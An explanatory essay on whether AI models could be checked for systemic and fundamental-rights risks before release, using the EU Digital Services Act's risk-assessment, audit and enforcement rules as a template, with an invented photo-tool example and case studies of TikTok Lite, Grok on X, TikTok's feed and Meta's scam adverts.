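# Checking AI models for systemic risk and effects on fundamental rights before release, and what the EU's Digital Services Act offers as a model

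## What would it mean to check an AI model before release?

General-purpose AI models are the large models behind coding assistants, chatbots such as ChatGPT, and many other products. Checking one before release means examining the harm it could do before the public can use it. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's 2022 law on online services, is one possible template. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess certain risks to society before they add a major new function. The question is whether a similar duty could work for AI models, including for their effects on fundamental rights such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination.

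Under the Digital Services Act, a platform assesses the risks of a new function itself and decides whether to launch it, without needing a regulator's approval. The text that the Council of the EU adopted requires the platform to assess the risks "prior to deploying" the function but to send its report to the authorities only "upon completion", and nothing in the relevant articles makes it wait for an answer. The European Commission, the EU's executive and the main supervisor of these services, can investigate and penalise the platform afterwards.

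Pre-market verification means any check of a product's risks that the maker, an outside evaluator or an authority must finish before the product is released. Official approval is much narrower and means that nobody may release the product until an authority permits it. The DSA requires pre-market verification but not official approval.

### Model, system and service

An AI model is the trained core of a product, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, treats a model as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and developers can build it into many products. The definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. Generality is hard to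 measure, so the Commission adopted a rule of thumb in guidelines of July 2025. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of training compute) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

Most people never use an AI model directly. A model becomes part of an AI system once someone adds other components, such as a user interface, and the system may then reach the public as an online service. For example, the ChatGPT chatbot is a system that combines OpenAI's GPT models with an interface, filters and a search tool. The DSA applies to the ChatGPT service, whose users in the EU can be counted. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated that service a very large online search engine, according to its announcement *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

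It is unsettled how far down the layers this designation reaches. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) put the number of EU users of ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million. They note that these are only some of ChatGPT's users and that the chat function does not necessarily search the web. They see a case for treating the chat function as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Even if that argument fails, they expect the assessment to cover the model to some extent, because the model's training data and its ranking of outputs affect the information that users get.

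The AI Act assigns different roles to the companies along this chain. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A downstream provider builds a system on top of a model, its own or another company's. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work. Suppose a software firm builds a tool for sorting job applications on one of OpenAI's models, and a supermarket chain uses the tool to decide whom to interview. OpenAI is the provider of the model, the software firm is the downstream provider and the supermarket is the deployer. If the tool unfairly rejects older applicants, the fault may lie in the model's training data, in the software firm's instructions to the model, or in the way the supermarket relies on the ranking. OpenAI can test only for the first before it releases the model, because the software firm's instructions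 and the supermarket's use of the ranking do not exist yet.

A firm that retrains somebody else's model can also become a provider. The Commission's guidelines, as quoted by the trade publication PYMNTS, require that the modification cause "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Most small adaptations would therefore leave the original developer as the model's only provider.

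"Release" also has a legal meaning. Most of the AI Act's duties for models depend on "placing on the market", which is when a provider first makes the model available in the EU in the course of business, for money or free of charge. A company that builds its model into its own product has also placed the model on the market, according to Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act. Purely internal uses that do not affect people's rights are exempt, except for the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's early 2025 Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*.

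Checking a model before release matters more when anyone will be able to download it. A company can alter or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Once it publishes a model for download, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and the European Commission accepts that some legal duties become harder to carry out.

### What the two laws regulate

The DSA regulates online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. It covers illegal content, advertising and the design of recommendation systems, among other things. Its heaviest duties apply to services that the Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. According to European Sources Online, the law entered into force on 16 November 2022, the Commission made the first designations on 25 April 2023, and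 the law has applied generally since 17 February 2024. Designated services have four months to comply, so the special duties began in late August 2023 for the first group and will begin in January 2027 for ChatGPT. From then on, a service must assess its risks every year and also before deploying any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A new or small service can launch without either assessment. ChatGPT, for example, had been open to the public for more than three and a half years when the Commission designated it.

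The AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks of their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities. It bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk uses of AI systems, such as sorting CVs or scoring credit, which the European Commission's *AI Act* lists. All providers of general-purpose models must provide documentation, and those with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Parliament and Council postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for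 AI inside regulated products. The provider of the model under the job-application tool therefore already has legal duties, but the high-risk rules for the tool itself do not yet apply.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

Both laws oblige companies to assess "systemic risk", and they mean different things by it. The DSA has no definition of the term, as CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism at the European University Institute, observes. Article 34(1) instead lists four kinds of harm that may stem from the design, functioning or use of a very large service:

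- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, with seven named in particular: human dignity, private life, data protection, freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and consumer protection;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

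Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets several conditions for a risk to count as systemic. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that others build on it. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the Commission's threshold for counting as general-purpose. The Commission can also designate models below the 10^25 threshold if their impact is equivalent.

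Election interference can count as a systemic risk under both the DSA and the AI Act. An advanced chatbot, offered through a very large service, might hold persuasive conversations with individual voters and repeat false claims about a candidate. This is a foreseeable negative effect on an electoral process under the DSA. It also fits the examples in *Recital 110* of the AI Act, which include harm to democratic processes and the spread of false content, and the chatbot's persuasive skill plausibly links the harm to high-impact capabilities.

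A downloadable model that helps someone build a biological weapon falls under the AI Act alone if the user runs it on a private computer, because there is no designated service on which the DSA could impose obligations. The Commission gives lower barriers to chemical and biological weapons as a standard example of systemic risk under the AI Act. Conversely, counterfeit goods on a large marketplace are a systemic risk under the DSA even if no AI model is involved.

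The difference in wording matters in practice for fundamental rights. Under the Digital Services Act, a very large service must consider "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on rights. On a literal reading of the AI Act, a model provider must consider harm to rights only where it arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale. Bias against older job applicants might fall outside that definition if a much weaker model would show it just as strongly, however many people it affected. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it did include threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, alongside cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). It is less clear how much ordinary discrimination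 this covers.

The lawmakers expected some overlap between the AI Act and the DSA for AI built into very large platforms and search engines. According to CMPF, Recital 118 of the AI Act treats a company that meets the DSA's risk management rules as also meeting the AI Act's, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. The risk of weapons development would be an obvious candidate for that exception.

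### Four forms of check

A check before release can be a self-assessment, a report to an authority, an outside evaluation or an official approval. These options differ in who judges the risk, who has to prove what, and whether the developer must wait before releasing the model.

| Form of check | Who judges | Who bears the burden of proof | Must the launch wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The company | The company need not convince anyone before launch; an authority that objects later must show that the assessment fell short | Only until the company has finished its own work |
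| Reporting to an authority | The company, with an authority reading its reasons | The company must disclose and explain; the authority must find grounds to intervene | At most until the company has filed its report, unless a standstill duty applies |
| Evaluation by an outsider | An independent evaluator | The company must give access; the evaluator must support its findings | Only if the rules make the evaluation a condition of launch |
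| Official approval | The authority | The company must show that the risks are acceptable | Yes, until the authority agrees |

Under the DSA, the company carries out the ad hoc assessment itself. It must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and hand them over on request, which imposes some discipline because the company knows an investigator may read its assessment. But the company also makes the first judgement on whether a new function is likely to have a critical impact, and if it judges this unlikely, it does no ad hoc assessment.

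The value of a report depends on when it arrives and what it contains. A DSA report can reach the Commission after the function has gone live. The AI Act requires earlier notice, within two weeks of a model's crossing the 10^25 threshold or of the provider's learning that it will. That can happen long before release, even before training ends, but the Commission learns only that a powerful model is coming, not whether it is safe. A standstill duty would give a report more force by banning the launch until an authority has decided or a waiting period has run out. Under EU merger control, for example, companies must notify a large merger and may not complete it in the meantime. If the authority doesn't object before the period ends, the merger may go ahead.

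Outside evaluation does not have to come before launch either. According to the European Commission's summary of the rule, very large services must undergo an independent audit at least once a year, and auditors can demand access to data, premises and information about algorithms. They check whether the company met its obligations during the audit period, rather than verifying a new function before it launches. For some high-risk systems, the AI Act does provide for evaluation before launch by notified bodies, which are organisations that test and certify products under EU law. Where their certificate is compulsory, they can hold up a launch much as an authority would. The Act does not require this step for general-purpose models.

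In the EU, a drug manufacturer must submit its evidence and receive official authorisation before selling a medicine. Neither the DSA nor the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models require similar approval.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a company has tested its model and still cannot tell whether it would help a novice make a pathogen. Under self-assessment, the company can decide that the remaining doubt is tolerable. Under a reporting duty, it can do the same unless the authority finds grounds to intervene. Under official approval, the doubt keeps the model off the market. Such doubt is likely to be common, since the EU's lawmakers accepted in *Recital 111* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) that a model's full range of capabilities "could be better understood after its placing on the market". An approval rule would then keep some models off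 the market because they lack evidence that could only come from their use.

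## What does the Digital Services Act require before launch?

Articles 34 to 42 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) set out the steps around a launch. Providers must assess a new function before launching it only if it is "likely to have a critical impact" on the service's systemic risks.

Fotomar, an invented company, runs a photo-sharing network with 60 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated the network as a very large online platform two years ago, so Fotomar already assesses its systemic risks every year. It now plans to launch a photo-editing tool on 1 October. A user uploads a picture and types an instruction, such as "put us on a beach", and an AI model returns an altered picture that the user can post straight away.

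### Does the tool need its own assessment?

The law does not define a critical impact, and Fotomar makes the first decision about whether the photo tool will have one. It has good reason to decide that it will, because the tool would let millions of people make realistic fake pictures of others inside a service built to spread pictures. MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok*, a commentary on the Commission's proceedings against the social network X over its built-in chatbot, similarly argues that image generators and AI assistants likely trigger a fresh assessment if they affect the creation or spread of harmful content.

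Fotomar could argue the opposite, that the tool might add little to existing risks because its users can already edit photos with other apps and post the results. The wording gives this argument some support, because the impact must be on "the risks identified" under Article 34, which suggests a comparison with the platform's earlier findings. But ease of use matters, because someone who would never install a separate app to make a fake nude picture might still try a button beneath a classmate's photo.

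Article 41 requires some internal control over such decisions. Fotomar must have compliance officers who are independent of its operational teams, and their head must report directly to top management. The officers must ensure that the company identifies and reports its systemic risks properly. The head may warn management about the photo tool, but the article does not give the head power to veto a launch.

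An outside check comes later, in the yearly audit. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires auditors to examine how a platform identified the functions likely to have a critical impact, and whether it did so correctly. If Fotomar wrongly decided that the photo tool needed no assessment, the auditors could report the mistake, but people might have been using the tool for months by then.

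The audit rules repeat the phrase "critical impact" without defining it. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which the Commission and the national regulators work together, publishes a yearly report on the most prominent systemic risks, but this helps only indirectly. The second report, from July 2026, lists generative AI features inside very large services among the factors that can increase risks to minors. The Board expressly says the report is not guidance on complying with Articles 34 and 35. But auditors must take such reports into account where they exist, so Fotomar could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen a problem.

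### What must the assessment cover?

If Fotomar decides that an assessment is due, it must consider all four kinds of systemic risk in Article 34(1). The photo tool plausibly raises each of them.

| Risk under the DSA | What Fotomar might find | A safeguard it might choose |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Users turn holiday photos of real people into sexual images | Block sexual edits of real people |
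| Fundamental rights | The tool lightens people's skin when users ask for a "professional" look | Test the model on photos of different groups and correct it |
| Civic discourse, elections and public security | A fake picture of a candidate taking a bribe spreads in election week | Put a visible label on every edited picture |
| Gender-based violence, public health, minors and well-being | Teenagers slim their bodies in every photo they post | Switch off body-shape edits for minors |

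Fotomar must then examine what increases or reduces each risk. Article 34(2) lists five factors: recommendation and other algorithms, content moderation, the terms of use and their enforcement, advertising systems, and data practices. For example, the recommendation algorithm might favour fake pictures because people stop to look at them, and software that recognises known abusive images might miss a picture the tool has just made. The company must also consider deliberate manipulation, such as a smear campaign run through a network of fake accounts. Finally, it must consider differences between regions and languages, because a filter that blocks abusive instructions in English but not in Estonian would leave people in Estonia less protected.

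The assessment must consider how severe and how probable each risk is. Recital 79 suggests asking whether a harm could affect many people, whether it is irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. Suppose 6 million people, 10% of Fotomar's users, try the tool in the first month, and one in 10,000 of them makes a sexual image of somebody without consent. That is 600 people abusing the tool. The probability per user is tiny, but the harm is severe because victims cannot recall the copies that others have saved. The law has no formula for combining severity and probability, and it sets no level of risk at which Fotomar must cancel the launch.

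As with ChatGPT, it is unsettled whether the assessment must cover the AI model behind the tool. That depends on what Article 34 means by "related systems, including algorithmic systems". Yaşar (2026), in *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, notes that the law does not define a related system and argues that Grok may well be one. X's users can open the chatbot inside the platform and post its images directly, and X belongs to the same business as xAI, which develops Grok. On this view, X's assessment should cover the image model itself, and X may have to change that model as a safeguard. Yaşar also gives the main reason for doubt, which is that lawmakers designed the DSA for services that carry other people's content, so content that a platform generates itself fits the law awkwardly.

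The question arose before Grok. Leerssen (2024) discussed Imagine in *Embedded GenAI on Social Media*. Meta had built this image generator into Facebook and Instagram in 22 countries, at first outside Europe. Leerssen wondered whether Meta's first published risk assessments would mention the tool, and how much of its assessment work a platform would have to document. If Fotomar had developed its own model, Yaşar's reasoning would apply almost unchanged. If it rented the model from another company, users would notice no difference, and Fotomar would still have to assess how the tool affects its network. But it might know little about the model's training data, and Article 34 puts no duty on the outside developer.

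The law is also vague about method. Under Recital 90, platforms should use the best available scientific knowledge, test their assumptions with the groups most at risk and, where appropriate, involve users' representatives, independent experts and civil society. Eder (2024) writes in *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* that the DSA describes the standards and processes only "in broad strokes". Fotomar could run 50,000 abusive instructions through the tool and count the failures, or it could hold two workshops and summarise the discussion. The test would give much better evidence about the sexual-image risk, but the workshops might reveal harms that the engineers had not thought of. Article 34 does not prescribe either method. After reviewing platforms' published assessments, the civil society groups Liberties and EPD asked the Commission for a more consistent framework so that outsiders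 could compare the assessments.

The law sets no minimum interval between the assessment and the launch. Fotomar could finish its assessment on 30 September and release the tool the next morning. That would satisfy the words "prior to deploying", but it would leave almost no time to fix anything. The Commission might then question whether the company had assessed the risks "diligently", as Article 34 also requires. The article also doesn't specify whether a trial with, say, 1% of users counts as deployment. Such a trial would produce some of the most useful evidence, but it would also expose 600,000 people to the tool.

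### Which safeguards must the platform adopt?

Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures that fit the risks the platform has identified. It lists eleven kinds of measures, including changing a function's design, testing and adapting algorithms, protecting children, and marking realistic fake images. None of these is compulsory in every case, so Fotomar could label all edited pictures, block sexual edits, or do both.

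Fotomar must also consider whether a safeguard would restrict people's rights. Blocking every edit of a politician's face would prevent some fake scandals, but also satire. Under Recital 86, platforms should give particular consideration to freedom of expression.

Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, reads the law as letting companies choose which risks to mitigate and how, under the Commission's supervision. A stricter reading finds support in Recital 86, under which platforms should "diligently mitigate the systemic risks identified". Fotomar could probably justify adding no safeguard against a minor risk, but it would struggle to defend launching without protection against sexual images if its own assessment had described that danger.

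The deadline in Article 34 applies to the assessment. Article 35 sets no separate launch deadline for safeguards, so the text does not explicitly require every measure to be in place on 1 October. But a platform that adds safeguards only after launch takes a legal risk, because the duty to mitigate applies from the first day of use and a fake image can cause harm within hours.

### Who sees the assessment, and when?

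Once the report is complete, Fotomar must send it without undue delay to the Commission and to its Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where it has its EU base. Under Article 42, the regulators receive the results of the assessment, the safeguards and, where applicable, information about the people Fotomar consulted. They can also request the supporting documents, which would include any test results for the photo tool.

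The public may have to wait much longer. Under Article 42, a platform must publish its assessments within three months of receiving its yearly audit report, and the European Board for Digital Services confirms that this includes ad hoc assessments. Suppose Fotomar's auditors deliver their report on 31 August each year. The assessment of a tool that launches on 1 October might then appear only at the end of November the following year, almost 14 months after launch. The Board describes the duty more strictly, saying that platforms must publish without undue delay.

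Fotomar may remove confidential information from the public version, as well as details that would weaken its security, such as a list of instructions that still get past its filter. It must send the regulators the complete report, with reasons for each removal.

Article 37 requires a yearly audit to check what the company says about its own compliance. Fotomar chooses and pays the auditors, but to limit conflicts of interest, the audit firm may not have sold it other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, and the fee may not depend on the result. Under the European Commission's audit rules, the auditors must check whether Fotomar assessed the photo tool on time and properly, and whether its safeguards are reasonable, proportionate and effective. They must test its algorithms if they have reasonable doubts. If they reach a negative conclusion on any one of the company's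 legal duties, their overall opinion on those duties must be negative. Fotomar then has a month to set out how it will follow the auditors' recommendations or explain why it will not, and it can keep the tool online in the meantime.

Audits can also leave gaps. Auditors base their criteria on information about the benchmarks the company uses to monitor its own compliance, although they may criticise those benchmarks. Sometimes they decline to reach a view. According to Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*, Meta's auditor did not assess compliance with most of the measures under Articles 34 and 35, because the Commission was already investigating the company over systemic risks. The published reports may not fill these gaps. Liberties and EPD found so little detail in them about the effects of safeguards that they considered it virtually impossible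 to judge whether the safeguards worked.

Article 40 lets researchers apply to a Digital Services Coordinator for access to a platform's data to study systemic risks in the EU or how well platforms reduce them. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and make their results public free of charge. The platform has 15 days to object that it does not have the data, or that access would endanger its security or trade secrets. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.

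Researchers might ask Fotomar how many edited pictures it removed and how many people saw them before removal, but those figures will not exist until the tool is in use. Article 40 gives access to data and does not mention a right to test an unreleased function, so researchers are more likely to discover harm after launch than to prevent it.

### What can the Commission do before and after launch day?

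Suppose Fotomar sends its report to the Commission on 24 September. The DSA does not require Fotomar to wait for a reply before launching, and no article sets a deadline for one. Fotomar may therefore launch on 1 October even if the Commission has not replied, but the Commission's silence does not count as approval.

In the week before launch, the Commission's mildest option is a request for information, which it can send before it opens formal proceedings. It might ask for the test results on sexual images and an explanation of how the filter works. It can also question other businesses that may know about a suspected infringement, possibly including the model's outside developer. After a simple request, the Commission can impose a fine only if the answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. If it requires the information by formal decision, it can also fine Fotomar for failing to reply.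 The maximum in both cases is 1% of annual income or worldwide turnover. But the Commission must allow a reasonable time to answer, and that time may run past 1 October.

The Commission can also investigate more forcefully. It can interview people who agree to talk, inspect Fotomar's offices, demand access to its databases and algorithms, and appoint outside experts. These steps might persuade Fotomar to postpone the launch, but they don't legally oblige it to.

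Interim measures are the first power that could take the tool offline. The Commission may order them during proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users and the evidence suggests, at first sight, that the platform has broken the law. Before 1 October, the second condition is hard to meet for the photo tool alone, because Fotomar does not breach the duty to assess "prior to deploying" until it deploys the tool without a proper assessment. The Act does not expressly rule out an earlier order, for example where the plan reveals an existing breach, but it gives the Commission no general power to hold back a launch because it has doubts.

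After launch, however, if abusive images begin to spread and the assessment barely mentions them, the Commission can open proceedings and order Fotomar to suspend the tool for a specified period. It can renew the order if necessary.

Fotomar might prefer to settle, for example by offering to block all edits of strangers' photos. The Commission could make that commitment legally binding and end the case. It can reopen the case if Fotomar breaks its promise, the facts change materially, or the company supplied misleading information.

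Without a settlement, the Commission can adopt a non-compliance decision. It must first send Fotomar its preliminary findings and give it at least 14 days to respond. In the decision, the Commission orders Fotomar to comply within a reasonable period. If Fotomar has breached the special duties of very large services, it must also draw up an action plan, including an independent audit of the remedies. The Board has a month to comment on the plan, and the Commission then has another to decide whether it is good enough. Because of these steps, a final remedy may arrive long after the harm.

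The Commission can add a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover if the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. If Fotomar has a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €120 million. The Commission can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €274,000 a day, to press the company to obey the decision. Fotomar can challenge both before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase them.

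If the infringement continues and causes serious harm, and the Commission has exhausted its other powers, it can ask the national coordinator to seek a court order restricting access to the service. It must first give interested parties at least 14 working days to comment.

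## Has the Digital Services Act stopped harmful launches?

The Digital Services Act has helped the European Commission push one new function off the EU market within weeks of its launch. The other main cases have moved more slowly, and in all of them the Commission opened proceedings only after people had started using the service. The TikTok Lite and Grok chatbot cases concern a missing assessment before launch, while most of the others concern how well platforms assess and reduce the risks of services they already run.

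### TikTok Lite

In April 2024 TikTok launched a second app, TikTok Lite, in France and Spain. Its rewards programme let adult users earn points by watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends, and exchange the points for Amazon vouchers or PayPal gift cards. The Commission feared that the programme would encourage addictive behaviour and suspected that TikTok had no effective way to keep children out.

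The Commission asked for the risk assessment on 17 April and gave TikTok 24 hours to send it (Lacourt, 2024, *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*). TikTok missed that deadline and then an extended one. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the programme. Two days later TikTok suspended it voluntarily. On 5 August the Commission legally bound TikTok to its promises to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get round the withdrawal. This was the first case the Commission closed under the DSA, 105 days after opening it (European Commission, 2024, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*).

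The case was simple because TikTok had a duty to assess the programme before launch. The Commission only had to ask for the report to establish that TikTok had not provided one. It would have needed evidence about users' behaviour to prove that the programme was addictive, and that takes time to gather. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, threatened to suspend the programme "unless TikTok provides compelling proof of its safety", which in effect put the burden of proof on the company. But TikTok had not needed official approval to launch the programme.

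It also helped that TikTok could drop the rewards without changing its main app and had launched them in only two EU countries. A platform would probably fight much harder for a function that brings in most of its revenue. The settlement also left the law less clear than a ruling would have, because the Commission ended the case without a final decision on whether TikTok had broken the DSA. Other platforms learned that the Commission would act on a missing report, but not where the threshold for a "critical impact" lies.

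### Grok on X

Grok is the main case involving generative AI. X began building the chatbot into its platform in 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. A feature that let X's users ask Grok to alter a photo of a real person launched on 29 December 2025, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Two days later Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and a flood of sexualised images followed.

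The most widely cited figure is that Grok made about 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, which drew a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. With the help of AI, CCDH classed 12,995 of the images, or 65%, as sexualised, and 101 of those as likely to show children. It then scaled the sample up to the roughly 4.62 million images it believed Grok had made in that period:

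101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

This figure is an estimate. The sample contained 101 such images, so chance alone gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in judging age from a picture could matter more, as could an error in the estimated total. The figure also covers all of X, not only its users in the EU. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH could not tell whether the original photos were already sexualised or whether the people in them had consented, though consent is no defence for images of children. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats the middle of the range as its minimum and applies a legal term to images that CCDH had sorted by appearance.

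Separate analyses support the general picture. The New York Times (2026) used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 that Grok had posted in the first week of January, and another to judge whether images were sexual. Reporters checked a selection by hand. The Decoder reports the resulting estimate as at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 images and found that 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That is four times CCDH's share for children, but the two results are compatible because the 2% includes 18-year-olds and non-sexual images.

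On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation to paying users, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. A day later, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible. X told TechSpot that it removes illegal content and permanently suspends accounts, and that anyone who makes such content with Grok "will suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". This reply covers users' conduct but not whether X had examined the risks before releasing the tool.

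On 26 January 2026, 12 days after X announced the second restriction, the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X diligently assessed and reduced the risks of Grok, and whether it completed an ad hoc risk assessment and sent it to the Commission before deploying functions with a critical impact. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that the risks "seem to have materialised". According to SCL, the suspected infringements concern Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2), which cover risk assessment, risk reduction and reporting. At the same time, the Commission extended an older investigation of X to cover the company's planned switch to a recommendation system based on Grok.

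More than ten months later, the case is still open. The Commission does not appear to have published even preliminary findings on Grok, so its suspicion that X skipped the ad hoc assessment remains unconfirmed. When the case opened, RTÉ reported that the Commission would send X further requests for information and hold interviews or inspections, and that the Irish regulator would take part because X has its EU base in Ireland.

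X's own reports suggest how the gap arose. Vergnolle examined three of X's yearly risk assessments and found that none mentioned Grok as a potential risk. In one, X described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread as a "low risk item". From the corporate and technical links between X and Grok, Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should therefore have assessed it. Yaşar reached a similar conclusion, but the Commission has not yet issued a decision on the point.

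Vergnolle sees a general weakness in self-assessment, which cannot reveal a risk if the company leaves out the risky product. The Commission could in principle have noticed the omission, because X had to send it yearly reports and anyone who knew the platform could see that they did not mention its chatbot, Grok. Yet the Commission opened formal proceedings over Grok's deployment only after users had made millions of sexualised images.

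A competent assessment would probably have found the danger. At CCDH's rate, a test of 1,000 requests like those X's users later made would have produced about five sexualised images of children and hundreds of sexualised images of adults. Testers would have had to guess what users would ask for, but undressing people in photos was an obvious form of abuse. It is less certain that X would have acted on the result. It had judged its controls on child abuse material adequate, and under the DSA it could have launched the feature after recording a similar judgement about Grok. The Commission would at least have had a document to challenge before the images spread, if X had sent it in time and officials had read it quickly.

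Vergnolle sees Grok as a test of whether the Commission can enforce the DSA at all. There is little doubt that child abuse images are illegal, so a failure here would be a bad sign for disputes over disinformation or addictive design. The US government is also pressing the EU to relax its enforcement. Her argument about the harm is persuasive, but the legal case is harder to make because the Commission must also show that X was responsible for assessing Grok.

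### How good are the assessments?

An assessment completed on time can still be too vague to be useful. Most of the evidence on quality comes from the yearly assessments rather than the ad hoc ones. The same article of the Act governs both, so weaknesses in the yearly reports are a reasonable guide to what a platform might produce before a launch.

On 6 November 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over its For You feed, which chooses videos for each user. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image receives more and more of them. The repetition may harm mental health even if each video is harmless. Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026) reports that the Commission accepts that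 TikTok identified some of these risks itself, but says the company failed to analyse them properly or adopt suitable safeguards.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) gives an example from TikTok's 2025 report. TikTok admits that repeated exposure to similar videos can harm well-being, but it assigns a single set of ratings to a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes dangerous challenges and social comparison. It rates severity as medium-high and harm as likely, and concludes that its safeguards reduce the overall risk from medium-high to medium. Readers cannot tell how much of that rating comes from rabbit holes, or whether the risk is greater for a 14-year-old than for an adult.

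The evidence for the lower rating is also weak. TikTok's main safeguard is a set of models that spread out similar videos in the feed. To support the medium rating, the report cites the number of videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the models deal with videos that the rules allow, so TikTok could remove every forbidden video and still show a teenager 50 permitted ones about losing weight. Isola notes that the report does not say how much repetition TikTok tolerates.

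TikTok may have had a way to get better evidence. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which said the company kept about 10% of its users as a control group that did not receive changes designed to prevent repeated exposure. Comparing that group with other users could show how well the changes worked, but withholding the changes would also leave many people without a protection the company believed they needed.

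The Commission tested the feed by obtaining internal documents and analysing around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. It concluded that the models were ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. An official said that investigators had not needed the exact algorithm. This suggests that a regulator can learn a lot about an AI system from its outputs, at least once the system is in use. The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, but this secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how strong the findings are.

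TikTok rejects the charges. In a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), it calls the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and says they distort how the platform works. It also says it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see.

On 3 December 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Scammers had bought millions of these adverts, which had generated billions of impressions in the EU. Some used AI-generated likenesses of public figures who appeared to recommend an investment. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that Meta did not properly assess how severe and probable the risk was, and paid too little attention to tactics that scammers used repeatedly.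 The Commission also accuses Meta of failing to detect fake accounts that posted scam adverts in bulk, and of giving users inadequate tools to report them.

If the Commission is right, Meta knew about the problem and did too little. The risk appeared in Meta's first four yearly reports for the two platforms and, according to the Commission, remained "largely unchanged". Better analysis alone would not have fixed this, because an assessment protects users only if the company acts on it. Meta "firmly" rejects the findings and says it fights scams and the criminals behind them, according to an Associated Press report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

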